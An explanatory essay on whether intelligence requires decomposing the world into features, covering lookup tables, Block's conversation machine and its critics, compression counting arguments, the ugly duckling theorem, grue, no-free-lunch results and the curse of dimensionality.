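# Does intelligence require decomposing the world into features, and how does such decomposition arise?

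## What does it mean to decompose the world into features?

In the study of intelligence, decomposition means describing or processing the world by its features or parts instead of as whole situations. A driver who stops at red lights relies on one feature of the scene, the colour of the light, and can ignore the weather and the make of the car ahead. A driver who could not pick out such a feature would need a separate response for every complete street scene, and learning to stop in one would not help in the next. Philosophers, computer scientists and neuroscientists have asked whether an intelligent agent has to work from features, and how evolution or learning could supply them.

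People who ask whether intelligence requires decomposing the world into features do not always mean the same thing. "Decomposing" can refer to how an agent describes a situation, how the world is made up, or how the agent's own machinery is organized. "Requires" can mean anything from "does so by definition" to "usually ends up doing so after training".

### Agents, policies and representations

artint.info's *Agents and Environments*, part of an online textbook by the computer scientists David Poole and Alan Mackworth, defines an agent as anything that acts in an environment. This includes a dog, a worm, a lamp and a corporation. An agent's policy is the rule, however implemented, that maps what the agent has observed to what it does.

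How a policy is implemented matters a good deal. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It senses which square it occupies and whether that square is dirty. A designer could write a table with one row for every possible history of readings, but the table would have to grow for as long as the machine ran. Three short instructions produce the same behavior: if the square is dirty, suck; if it is clean and on the left, move right; otherwise, move left. The two designs share a policy and differ only in how they work inside, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the machine clean.

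A representation is an internal state that carries information about the world and helps to produce the agent's behaviour. In many agents researchers now study, the representations are in a neural network, a mathematical function composed of many simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by adjustable weights, and passes on a result. Training adjusts these weights until the network performs well, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts them in the direction that reduces the network's error.

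### States, features and objects

Poole and Mackworth's *Dimensions of Complexity of Intelligent Agents* distinguishes three levels at which an agent can describe its world. At the simplest level, the agent names whole states. For example, the thermostat in artint.info's *Agent Design Space*, a later version of the same scheme, is either off or heating, and the room is cold, comfortable or hot. An engineer can write down the right response to each of the six combinations.

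At the next level, the agent uses features. A feature is a property of a situation that an agent can register and use separately from the rest. A program that diagnoses faults in a house's wiring might have one feature for the position of each switch and another for whether each light works. Thirty on/off features like these can distinguish more than a billion states, too many to list by hand.

The third level consists of objects and the relations between them. With 1,000 students and 100 courses, there are 100,000 facts of the form "this student passed that course", and so 2 to the power of 100,000 possible states. An agent that has the notions of student, course and grade can learn once how passing depends on the grade and apply the rule to everybody, including students who have not enrolled yet. Russell and Norvig call the three levels atomic, factored and structured. Their example of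 a scene that calls for objects is a truck that cannot back into a dairy farm because a loose cow is in the way. Nobody would have given an agent a feature for exactly that situation in advance. Describing the world by objects still counts as decomposition, because it generates features in large numbers.

Features also have drawbacks. Poole and Mackworth note that features usually depend on one another, so some combinations never occur. Reasoning with features can also be harder. An agent that lists every state can work out what follows from its knowledge in time proportional to the length of the list. When the agent uses features instead, the same problem is NP-complete, and most computer scientists expect that no method solves such problems quickly in every case. This drawback is limited, though, because the list of states itself grows exponentially with the number of features.

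### A ten-feature example

Suppose a booking program has to put a value on package holidays. An offer may or may not include each of ten features, such as a flight, a hotel, breakfast, a pool or a sea view, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible offers.

The program could keep the values in a lookup table, which stores a separate value for each complete input. The table needs 1,024 entries, and an eleventh feature doubles that to 2,048. If the program finds that it has overvalued one offer with a sea view, it corrects only that entry, and the values of the other 511 offers with a sea view stay the same.

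Or the program could add up a separate effect for each feature:

value = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

Here each x is 1 if the offer has the feature and 0 if it does not, each w is the worth of that feature, and b is the value of an offer with none of the features. The rule takes eleven numbers, one for each of the ten features plus b, and an eleventh feature would add one more. Correcting the worth of a sea view changes the value of all 512 offers that have one.

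The saving exists only because the effects do not interact. In *Preferences and Utility* (artint.info), Poole and Mackworth call this assumption additive independence and warn that it is strong and often wrong. Under it, a sea view must add the same amount whatever else the offer contains. Their counterexample is a flight and a hotel for the same day, which are worth little unless the traveller has both. Suppose an offer with neither is worth 0, a flight alone 0, a hotel alone 0, and the two together 10. The three zeros force b and both weights to be zero, so the adding rule values the complete trip at 0 instead of 10.

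The rule gives the right answer if we add the term c × x₁ × x₂, which is zero unless flight and hotel are both present, and set c = 10. This interaction between two features increases the rule from eleven numbers to twelve. But ten features form 45 pairs, and if every pair interacts, the rule needs 56 numbers. If every trio interacts as well, it needs 176. With interactions of every order, it needs 1,024 and is equivalent to the lookup table.

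| On/off features | Lookup table | Adding rule, no interactions | Adding rule, every pair interacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 56 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 | 211 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 31 | 466 |

The size of the rule therefore depends on how many features interact at once. If five of the ten affect one another in arbitrary ways and the other five act alone, the program needs a table of 32 entries for the first group and five weights for the second, 37 numbers in all.

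The booking program also helps distinguish three claims that people often confuse: that an agent holds certain information, that it holds it compactly, and that it holds it in separate parts. The lookup table contains the value of a sea view, because anyone can subtract the entry for an offer without one from the entry for the same offer with one, but it doesn't store that information compactly. The adding rule does, and because it has a weight for each feature, it also stores the information in separate parts. A compact rule need not have separate parts, though. If the program stored the sum and difference of the weights for breakfast and pool instead of the weights themselves, it would still have eleven numbers and give every offer the same value as before, but changing either of the new numbers would change the value of both breakfast and pool.

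### Features, factors and modules

Unlike the holiday offers, most inputs don't come with their features already marked. A black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 on/off values, and so 2^784 possible states. Each pixel is a feature in the limited sense that the agent can register it separately, but you can learn very little from one pixel about whether the image shows a 3 or an 8. According to artint.info, systems that read handwriting rely on features such as line segments, which depend on many pixels together, and modern systems learn which features are useful. So decomposing the input means finding properties that bear on what the agent should do, not just having many sensors.

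A second use of the word concerns the world. A factor is a part of the process generating the world whose state can be tracked separately from the other parts. The weather and the football results are separate factors in this sense, whether or not anyone has noticed. The precise notion behind "separately" is conditional independence: two things are conditionally independent if, once you know a third, learning one of them tells you nothing more about the other. artint.info's *Independence* has the formula:

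P(X | Y, Z) = P(X | Z)

X is conditionally independent of Y given Z when the probability of X given both Y and Z is the same as its probability given Z alone. In an example from artint.info's *Belief Networks*, a fire produces smoke and also sets off a heat alarm. Hearing the alarm makes smoke more likely, but someone who already knows that there is a fire learns nothing about the smoke from the alarm.

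An agent that is unsure about several factors can keep track of them in two ways. A joint representation tracks every combination of factor states, so each added factor multiplies its size. A factored representation tracks each factor separately, so each added factor increases its size by a fixed amount. (AI textbooks also use "factored" more loosely, for any description by features.) Ten on/off factors have 1,024 combinations, so a joint representation needs 1,023 probabilities, with the last one following because they must sum to one. A factored representation needs ten. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) calculate that for five factors with three states each, the joint representation needs 242 dimensions and the factored one needs 10. They then test which of the two a trained network forms.

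They also prove that keeping separate records loses nothing if the agent's beliefs about the factors start out independent and each factor evolves independently of the others given what the agent observes. Under those conditions, the beliefs stay independent. Otherwise, separate records drop any links between the factors. An observation can create such a link. Suppose ability and hard work are unrelated among students, half of the students have each quality, and students write good exam answers exactly when they have at least one of the two. A teacher who reads good answers is left with three equally likely cases: able and hard-working, able only, or hard-working only. Each quality now has a probability of two thirds. If the teacher kept only those two figures and multiplied them, the chance that the student has neither quality would come out as one in nine, though the good answers have already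 ruled that out. The teacher would also lose the information that a student who did not work hard must be able.

"Decomposition" can also mean dividing the agent's own mechanism into parts. Modularity is the degree to which a system's parts interact more within themselves than with one another. Poole and Mackworth treat it as a separate dimension from representation. Their delivery robot can have one module that keeps it upright and another that plans its coffee deliveries, whatever terms each module uses to describe the world. A travel firm with an office for each country, and a complete lookup table in every office, is modular but uses hardly any features. Conversely, a network could compute a value for each of ten features without being modular, if every unit contributed to all ten.

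Finding one kind of decomposition is therefore weak evidence for another. An agent in a world made of independent factors can save memory by tracking them separately, but it doesn't have to, and its wiring doesn't have to be divided along the same lines.

### Four senses of "requires"

Poole and Mackworth argue that an intelligent agent "needs" the richest option on each of their dimensions, including objects and relations. "Needs" can be read here in at least four ways.

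The claim that intelligence requires decomposition could be about what "intelligence" means. On this reading, a system that only looked up its responses would not be intelligent, however well it behaved. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a conversation machine of this kind to argue the point, and thought experiments like his are the main evidence. If intelligence means performing well across many tasks, theorems about capable agents are also relevant, because they derive what information any agent that meets a given standard of performance must contain. Showing that the agent must contain this information in separate parts takes a further argument. artint.info comes close to a claim about meaning when it says that a compact representation indicates understanding, because the agent has captured some regularity in its domain.

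Russell and Norvig object to lookup tables for a different reason. They concede in *Intelligent Agents* that a table-driven agent "does do what we want", since it implements the right policy, but they point out that no physical agent could store the table for any realistic task. The need for something other than a table therefore comes from physical limits on storage, and the evidence for it is counting arguments, which rule out the complete table without showing what has to replace it. The booking program that stored sums and differences, for example, was just as small as the one with a weight for each feature. artint.info draws the stronger conclusion, that neither states nor features are enough and the agent must reason about objects and relations, only for tasks with an unlimited number of cases, such as all the sentences of a language.

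Russell and Norvig add that no agent could learn all the right table entries from experience, and no designer would have time to fill them in by hand. In the ten-feature example, if no features interact, the whole adding rule can be worked out from the exact values of eleven offers, one with no features and ten with a single feature each. The table needs the values of all 1,024 offers, because knowing one entry doesn't help predict another. A requirement based on limited data would remain even with unlimited memory. Learning theory can help assess it, as can tests of whether agents respond correctly to new cases. Evolution faces the same limit as individual learners, since a lineage of animals encounters a limited number of situations.

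On the weakest reading of "requires", selection or training usually produces decomposition. Evolutionary simulations, training experiments, and measurements of the representations inside AI models and brains all provide direct evidence about this claim. One capable system without separate parts would be only an exception to it, though the same system would refute the stronger claim that every capable system must have such parts. If a hundred training runs all produced separate features, that would show what that kind of training tends to produce, but not whether an agent could have managed without them.

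## Could a lookup table be intelligent, and how large would it be?

Either a lookup table or three instructions could run Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner, and its job is so easy that the choice hardly matters. Conversation is harder, but Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a lookup table that could talk sensibly about anything for an hour. He argues that it would not be intelligent at all. If Block is right, intelligence depends on more than behaviour. That would still leave open whether it depends on decomposition, and whether anybody could build such a table.

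### A machine that looks up its side of a conversation

Block argues against a definition of intelligence that grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Under this definition, intelligence is the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to whatever anyone types. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else. To make the definition easier to defend, Block grants that "sensible" can be defined in terms of behaviour, and he requires only the capacity to reply, not actual replies, so that a paralysed person still counts as intelligent.

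The argument has five steps:

1. A person can type only so much in an hour, and a keyboard has a limited number of characters. The number of strings of sentences that people could type in an hour is therefore enormous but finite.
2. Some of these strings read as conversations in which at least one party always talks sense. A very large team with a very large grant could in principle list them all. To make the replies convincing, the team might give what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said.
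3. A simple machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds every string that begins with it, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the strings that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth, and so on.
4. The list covers everything the judge could type, so the machine has the capacity that the definition asks for.
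5. All the machine does is match strings. It has "the intelligence of a toaster", and any wit in its replies belongs to the people who wrote them.

So the definition fails, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. Block calls this view psychologism.

The example also works with vision instead of typing. Block imagines a Martian whose eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots, like those in a newspaper. Nobody would deny that the Martian is intelligent just because its eyes work this way. But the number of possible pictures of a given grain is finite, and so is the number of possible sequences of them in an hour. A robot could therefore, in principle, look up what to do after each sequence.

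The fifth step relies on a judgement that readers may not share, and Block supports it with a chess example. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Jones seems brilliant until you learn the method. Block argues that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for performances that mislead us in this way, so he isn't giving the word a new meaning. He denies that the machine is intelligent because its processing is so elementary, and he adds in a note that it would be no more intelligent if its list had arisen by a cosmic accident, with no clever authors behind it.

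Block says the machine's processing lacks a certain "richness", which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He wishes he could say more about what better processing would consist of, but he doesn't think he has to. If someone's definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, you could reject it without having a definition of your own.

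That is a fair defence of his conclusion, but it doesn't fully establish that intelligence requires decomposition. The machine uses no features, in the sense that no entry in its list informs another. It also never learns or draws an inference, and any of these could be the richness it lacks. Features alone can't be enough, since the rule for pricing package holidays has a weight for each feature and nobody would call it a mind. Block also claims only that some ways of producing behaviour rule out intelligence, not that all intelligent beings must process information in the same way.

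### Is the machine's processing really to blame?

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, finds fault with the lookup-table machine's linguistic behaviour and concludes that the example supports a version of behaviourism instead of refuting it. The behaviour has oddities that an hour of typed conversation might not reveal. The machine has to stop when its stored strings run out, and a list compiled last year contains nothing about this morning's news. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, adds that judges who compared notes might identify the machine, because the same table governs all its conversations.

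Block answers the first two points. People also have to stop, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years, and a castaway who has missed 25 years of news can still be intelligent. These answers are reasonable, but they deal only with those particular oddities. If Ben-Yami is right that the machine's flaw is somewhere in how it talks, the example gives us no reason to look inside an agent for features or anything else.

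McDermott's main argument is that the table might be intelligent. Suppose cognitive scientists write a program that models Aunt Bertha accurately and is as intelligent as she is. It runs a loop in which it reads a message, updates its beliefs and replies. Because the test lasts an hour, the loop repeats a limited number of times. Compilers, which translate a programmer's text into machine instructions, sometimes speed up such a loop by writing out several rounds in a row. McDermott writes out every round and works out in advance what the program would do for each message the judge could send. The result is a gigantic set of if-then statements equivalent to the table. None of these steps changes any reply or requires anyone to imagine what Aunt Bertha would say. McDermott sees no step at which the intelligence could have disappeared, so he thinks we can't dismiss the possibility that it is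 still there.

The lack of a clear stopping point is weaker evidence than it may seem. Removing sand from a heap one grain at a time eventually leaves no heap, even though no single grain makes the difference. The transformation also changes how facts are stored. The original program could store the fact that Aunt Bertha is married in one place and consult it whenever a question involved her husband. In the finished table, that fact affects a huge number of separate replies, and correcting it would mean correcting them all. If the table is still intelligent, then an agent can be intelligent without features. If it isn't, one possible reason is the loss of these shared parts, but another is that the table looks up replies instead of working them out.

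Other critics object that the machine couldn't exist. Block considers an estimate that starts from 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred of them, which gives 10^1500 strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, and a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim.

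One could then amend the definition so that an intelligent system must also avoid an explosion in the resources it needs. Block replies that anyone who adds this condition has already conceded that inner processing matters. He also argues that the condition is ambiguous. If the system only has to postpone the explosion until the test is over, a cleverly trimmed table might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, human beings might not qualify, because our minds may only postpone it.

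Shieber, in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), grants the logical point but defends a version of the amended definition that forbids storage from growing exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber argues that this condition is principled because it expresses precisely the requirement that the agent must not have memorised its answers. Passing the test would then be very strong evidence of intelligence in any universe with limited storage. Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), reaches a similar conclusion using the simpler task of adding up a list of numbers.

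Some critics go further and argue that, to explain how a small program could pass the Turing test, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson (2011), who reports this argument in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, finds it extremely interesting but is reluctant to accept that a program's size could settle whether it has a mind. The argument gives a plausible explanation of how the program works, but it is not a proof, because nobody has shown that abstract concepts are the only way to make such a program small.

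### How fast the table grows

Aaronson counts bits, the yes-or-no units of information, instead of sentences. People usually decide within a few seconds whether they are dealing with a conscious being, so 10^20 bits is a generous limit on what two people would exchange before deciding. A table could list every possible history of their conversation up to that length, along with what one of them would do next in each case. Almost all of its entries would be responses to gibberish, and it would be much too large to fit in the observable universe. But it would be finite, so a computer with enough storage could use it. Aaronson argues that showing computers can't converse like people therefore requires considering how much time and memory the task takes, not just what is computable.

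The table grows exponentially because each further bit doubles the number of possible histories. If the judge answers one yes-or-no question about herself, the table must cover two cases. After ten answers there are 1,024 cases, and after a hundred there are more than 10^30. Doubling the length of a conversation only doubles the length of its transcript, but it squares the number of conversations the table must cover.

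Trimming the table helps less than one might hope. Block describes a version in which the machine has one fixed reply to each message and stores shared openings only once, so that the table branches only when the judge speaks. If the judge contributes half of the hundred sentences, the estimate falls from 10^1500 to 10^750. McDermott tries limiting the judge to messages of 500 characters, made up mostly of the 10,000 commonest words. That still leaves more than 10^367 possible messages at each turn. (McDermott puts the total for fifty turns at 10^17,500, but his own figures multiply out to more than 10^18,000.)

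| Conversation | Assumption | Size of table |
|---|---|---|
| One hour, whole strings | 100 sentences, 10^15 choices for each | 10^1500 |
| One hour, branching only for the judge | 50 sentences, 10^15 choices for each | 10^750 |
| McDermott's restricted messages | 50 messages, over 10^367 choices for each | over 10^18,000 |
| Aaronson's generous limit | every history of up to 10^20 bits | about 10^(3 × 10^19) |

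Shieber asks how long a conversation the largest possible table could handle. If the universe were filled with the smallest regions that could hold a bit according to quantum theory, it would hold less than 10^200 bits. A table of that size can distinguish conversations of about 670 bits, because 2^670 is roughly 10^200. English is predictable enough that it carries only about one bit per character, so 670 bits is some 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the table would cover less than five minutes of speech.

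Shieber's estimate ignores the time it would take to fetch a reply from the other side of the universe. A later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014), accounts for the speed of light, which lowers the limit from 37 seconds to 27. For a machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre, the limit is 5.6 seconds. More room makes very little difference, since a universe ten times as old would add only 0.6 seconds to the original 37.

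A judge sees only a few conversations, and a machine could have memorised them. Shieber answers this objection with a sampling argument. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations. Its chance of doing so in three quarters of 100 conversations picked at random is about 1 in 500, and with 1,000 conversations it is less than 1 in 10^27. These exact odds don't apply to real judges, who don't pick conversations at random. But a machine that has memorised a small share of the possibilities would still fail as soon as a judge took the conversation somewhere it hadn't memorised, which takes no special skill.

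These limits apply to complete tables and don't show that every program able to converse must be enormous. Aaronson mentions the speculation that no program can do much better than the table, and notes that this would be very hard to prove. Language models now make the speculation difficult to believe, since they can talk for hours about almost anything and their weights fit on ordinary disks, however much lookup they do internally.

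A lookup table would grow even faster with input from other senses than with speech. Covering just the first image an agent sees would take about 10^236 entries, one for each possible 28 × 28 black-and-white image, which is more than Shieber's universe could hold.

### A lookup table that plays perfect chess

Lookup tables work very well when the number of cases is small enough. The best-known example is the chess endgame tablebase, which records, for every position with only a few pieces left, whether the player to move will win, draw or lose if both sides play perfectly. To choose a move, a program looks up the positions it could move to and takes the best one. It never turns a winning position into a draw or a loss, and it does this without using features such as an exposed king or a passed pawn.

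A program can compute the entries by starting with all the checkmates and working backwards. If a player can move to a position that is lost for the opponent, the program marks the current position as a win. If every move leads to a position that the opponent wins, it marks the position as a loss. It repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

This real table was built mechanically, roughly as McDermott suggests. Its moves don't reflect any grandmaster's thinking, and there are many that no person understands. If you still feel that a program reading from it doesn't understand chess, Block's note about the cosmic accident explains that reaction better than his remark about the programmers' cleverness.

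Programmers have completed chess tablebases for up to seven pieces, including the two kings, and have begun work on eight. Progress is slow because each added piece multiplies the number of positions. Seven different pieces can stand on 64 squares in 64 × 63 × 62 × 61 × 60 × 59 × 58 ways, or about 3 trillion. An eighth piece can stand on any of the 57 remaining squares, which raises the number to nearly 180 trillion. Some of these arrangements are illegal, but the count covers just one selection of pieces, and there are many selections. For the whole game, each square can be empty or hold one of twelve kinds of piece, so there are at most 13^64 arrangements, or about 10^71. The rules exclude the great majority, but far too many remain to store. A program that plays from the opening position therefore has to judge most positions without looking them up.

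Even tablebases aren't pure lookup tables. Once castling is no longer possible, a position and its left-right mirror image always have the same result, so one entry can serve for both. This works only because the remaining rules of chess treat left and right the same.

### Why most tables can't be compressed

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1949 how unusual such savings are. He was writing about electrical circuits, but the same counting argument works for any kind of description. (Shieber traces the idea behind Block's machine to a passage that Shannon and John McCarthy published in 1956.)

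Take a table that gives a yes or no for every combination of n on/off features. It has 2^n entries, and each of them can be filled in two ways, so the number of different tables is

2^(2^n)

With ten features there are 1,024 entries and 2^1024 possible tables. Suppose we want to replace a table with a shorter description, such as a program written in bits. There are fewer than 2^1014 descriptions shorter than 1,014 bits, and each describes at most one table. So fewer than one table in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits out of 1,024. This is true in any programming language, because there are always far fewer short descriptions than tables.

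For most functions, a circuit is no more compact than the table either. A circuit consists of gates, each of which combines two on/off signals into one. Describing a gate means specifying which of 16 kinds it is, which takes four bits, and where its two inputs come from. With thirty features and 20 million gates, this takes about 52 or 53 bits per gate, or 1.05 billion bits for the circuit. The table has 2^30 one-bit entries, or about 1.07 billion bits. There are therefore far fewer circuits of this size than possible tables, so nearly every yes-or-no function of thirty features needs more than 20 million gates. In general, as McDermott mentions in passing, the expected number of gates for a random function grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

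Suppose an agent can tolerate some mistakes, so a description only has to get 90% of a table's entries right. Each description then covers many tables, because the mistakes could be anywhere. But most tables still need a description more than half as long as the table itself.

All these results are about typical tables, whose entries are unrelated. Useful tasks are rarely like that. The additive holiday rule needed eleven numbers instead of 1,024 because the features had independent effects, and chess positions come in mirror-image pairs because the rules are symmetrical. If a small program does well at a task with a vast number of cases, the task must have some regularity that the program exploits. In a world without such regularities, no agent could do much better than a table. A table of any useful size wouldn't fit in a brain, let alone a genome, so agents there would mostly have to guess.

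### A small program need not have separate features

Levesque imagines a person who can't add, sitting in a room and receiving lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. The first of two books in the room is a lookup table. It has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels, with the correct total at the end of each path. The person can find the answer without adding anything. But the book would need 10^200 entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100.

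The second book is a pamphlet containing a 10 × 10 table of sums of single digits and a few procedures for using it. The person works through the last digits of all twenty numbers, writes down the last digit of the result, carries the rest to the next column, and continues to the left. Levesque argues that someone who memorises this pamphlet has learned to add rather than to fake addition, even if they have no idea that the symbols stand for numbers. With roughly one more page, the pamphlet would work for lists of any length.

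The pamphlet still contains a lookup table, whose size can vary. Adding two digits at a time takes a 100 × 100 table, while adding in binary takes only a 2 × 2 table. At the other extreme, the person could add the numbers on the list one after another using a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. The device would need 10^20 entries, which Levesque considers close to the limit of what people could build. An agent can therefore use both decomposition and lookup, by looking up small pieces and combining them, and its memory limits how large the pieces can be.

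McDermott describes the same kind of saving in conversation. A judge might say "My name is Pradeep" and ask for the name again later. A complete table needs a separate copy of everything that follows for each possible name. A programmer would instead store the name in one place and insert it where needed, so that one copy works for every name. The name is then a feature, because the program registers it and uses it separately from the rest of the conversation. McDermott doesn't allow this shortcut in the table, because enough shortcuts would turn the table into an ordinary attempt at artificial intelligence.

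Levesque concludes that once the complete table is ruled out, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. This is partly right, because if a program is much smaller than the table it replaces, some of its parts must serve for many different inputs. But such a part need not represent any single property of the inputs, and the booking program's sums and differences did not.

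A machine could keep its running total in scrambled form by multiplying each number by 37 and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. The number 12 becomes 40, because 12 × 37 = 444, which leaves 40. The number 5 becomes 84. To add them, the machine adds 40 and 84 to get 124, which leaves 23. At the end it unscrambles the result by multiplying by 71 and taking the remainder again, which turns 23 into 17. These constants work for totals up to 100, and larger ones would handle Levesque's lists.

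The machine gives the same answers as one that stores its totals plainly, and its program is only a few numbers longer. Its memory holds all the information compactly, but no stored digit corresponds to the tens or the units of the total. Totals of 12, 13 and 22, for example, are stored as 40, 77 and 06, so adding one to either digit of 12 changes both stored digits. The machine still uses some decomposition, because it takes the list one number at a time.

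A program can also have separate parts of the wrong kind, as in another of Block's examples, a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. Unlike the talking table, it doesn't have to grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, because it solves the same equations repeatedly. It tracks each particle but has no part for the topic of conversation or the judge's name. Block was inclined to deny that such a machine would be intelligent, but according to Shieber, he later said that his claims about simulations of this kind went too far.

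A complete table would be too large to store for nearly every task that interests us, but the plain adding machine and the scrambled one need about the same amount of storage. So if agents tend to keep features apart, the reason must be something other than size, such as how easily they can learn a feature or change it without disturbing the rest.

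## Can an agent generalise to new cases without features?

In the booking program's lookup table, the value of one offer doesn't help predict the value of another, so the program can't estimate the value of an offer it hasn't stored. To do so, it has to treat the new offer as similar to some of the stored ones. Features are one way to do this, since two offers can be similar in both having a sea view. But an agent might also judge how similar two whole situations are without dividing them up.

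### Why counting shared properties fails

Satosi Watanabe showed in 1969 that if we measure similarity by counting the properties two things share, without favouring any particular features, then any two different things are equally similar. He called this the ugly duckling theorem, because by this measure a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

Take a white male swan, a white female swan and a grey male duckling. A predicate is a description that is true of some things and false of others. Three birds can form eight groups, including the empty one, and each group has a predicate that picks it out:

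| Predicate | Male swan | Female swan | Duckling |
|---|---|---|---|
| is a bird | yes | yes | yes |
| is white | yes | yes | no |
| is male | yes | no | yes |
| is grey or female | no | yes | yes |
| is white and male | yes | no | no |
| is female | no | yes | no |
| is grey | no | no | yes |
| is both white and grey | no | no | no |

The swans share two predicates, "is a bird" and "is white". The male swan and the duckling also share two, "is a bird" and "is male". The female swan and the duckling share "is a bird" and "is grey or female". With more birds, every pair would still share the same number of predicates, because any two of n things share 2^(n−2).

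In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson argues that it is harder than it looks to exclude "grey or female" from the list of properties on the grounds that it isn't a real one. One influential theory admits "white and male" but rejects "grey or female", and Blumson argues that this theory gives each thing at most one property, so nothing resembles anything. Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and give more weight to the natural or important ones. If "is white" counts three times as much as the others, the two swans score four and the other pairs still score two.

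These weights are an inductive bias, a preference among solutions that fit the same data. The theorem shows that judgements of likeness need some bias. It doesn't show that the agent must represent whiteness separately, because a built-in list of three numbers, one for each pair of birds, would produce the same judgements.

### Green and grue

Features don't remove the need for a bias, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed with an example about emeralds. In his example, a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses disagree about any emerald first examined after the date, which would be blue under the second.

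The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date and that of "green" doesn't. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, so for them "green" would be the word that depends on a date. Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. This describes the bias people have but doesn't prove that it will keep working.

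*Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) treats grue and the ugly duckling as cases of one general theorem, but they are problems for different agents. The ugly duckling is a problem for an agent with no preferred features, while an agent that had grue among its preferred features would generalise confidently and make wrong predictions about emeralds.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems apply to every kind of learner. Suppose the booking program has to predict which offers customers will like, and it has the answers for 1,000 of the 1,024. The remaining 24 answers have 2^24 possible combinations, or about 17 million. Customers like any given one of the 24 offers in exactly half of these combinations. If all the combinations are equally likely, every method of prediction is right half the time on average for offers it hasn't seen, which is no better than tossing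 a coin.

Researchers often choose between learning methods by holding back some data and picking the method that predicts that data best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, concludes that picking the worst method would do just as well, averaged over all possible problems. The case for any method therefore depends on an assumption about which problems it will be used on. Wolpert doesn't claim that all problems are equally likely, but he argues that observing that some are more common than others doesn't tell us which method suits them.

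Sterkenburg and Grünwald are less sceptical in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022). Many standard methods take a set of candidate rules as input along with the data, and we can show that such a method does well relative to whichever set we give it. But according to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), we can't guarantee that a particular set will work for every problem, even if we choose it for its simplicity.

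An agent's bias could be a general preference for simplicity, with no list of features. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data usually have short descriptions and that neural networks favour rules with short descriptions. They rearranged tables of data about advertising clicks and airline delays as images, then trained networks designed for pictures on them. The networks generalised, although the tables had no spatial structure. Goldblum and colleagues also found that the language model GPT-3 favoured simple sequences of numbers over complicated ones, and that untrained networks with random weights did too.

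Simplicity depends partly on the language of description, though. In a language with a short word for "grue", the grue hypothesis is simple. Switching languages lengthens the shortest description by no more than the length of a translation program. That added length hardly matters for a huge body of data, but it could easily determine which of two rules as short as these is simpler.

### Judging by overall similarity

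In *Similarity, Properties and Concepts*, Olson uses grue to argue that similarity can't rest on shared properties, because if it did, nobody could explain why predictions using "green" are better than those using "grue". If similarity is more basic than properties, perhaps an agent could generalise from similarity alone.

The simplest way to generalise without features is the nearest-neighbour method. The agent stores examples, as a lookup table does, but gives a new input the answer stored for the most similar example. This works well if inputs vary in only a few ways. Suppose an ice-cream seller wants to predict sales from the temperature. If the seller has records from ten days with temperatures spread evenly over the usual range, no temperature in that range is far from a recorded one. If sales also depend on the hour, the seller needs records for ten hours at each of the ten temperatures,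 or 100 in total. With ten such quantities, the seller needs ten billion records.

This is the curse of dimensionality. As Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, put it, the distance δ between neighbouring examples shrinks very slowly as the number of examples P grows:

δ ∝ P^(−1/d)

Here d is the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary. For ImageNet, a standard collection of about ten million pictures, one estimate of d is 50. With d = 50, going from one example to ten million reduces the distance only to 72% of its original value. Reducing it to 37% would take e^50 examples, or about 5 × 10^21. Networks trained on ImageNet still recognise new pictures, so the task must have some structure that makes such dense coverage unnecessary. Answers that change smoothly from one input to the next would help, but Cagnetta and colleagues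 calculate that in so many dimensions they would have to be unrealistically smooth.

Irrelevant differences add to the problem. Suppose only the sea view affects an offer's value. A stored offer that matches the new one only in the sea view has the right value, but it counts as much less similar than an offer that matches in everything except the sea view and has the wrong value.

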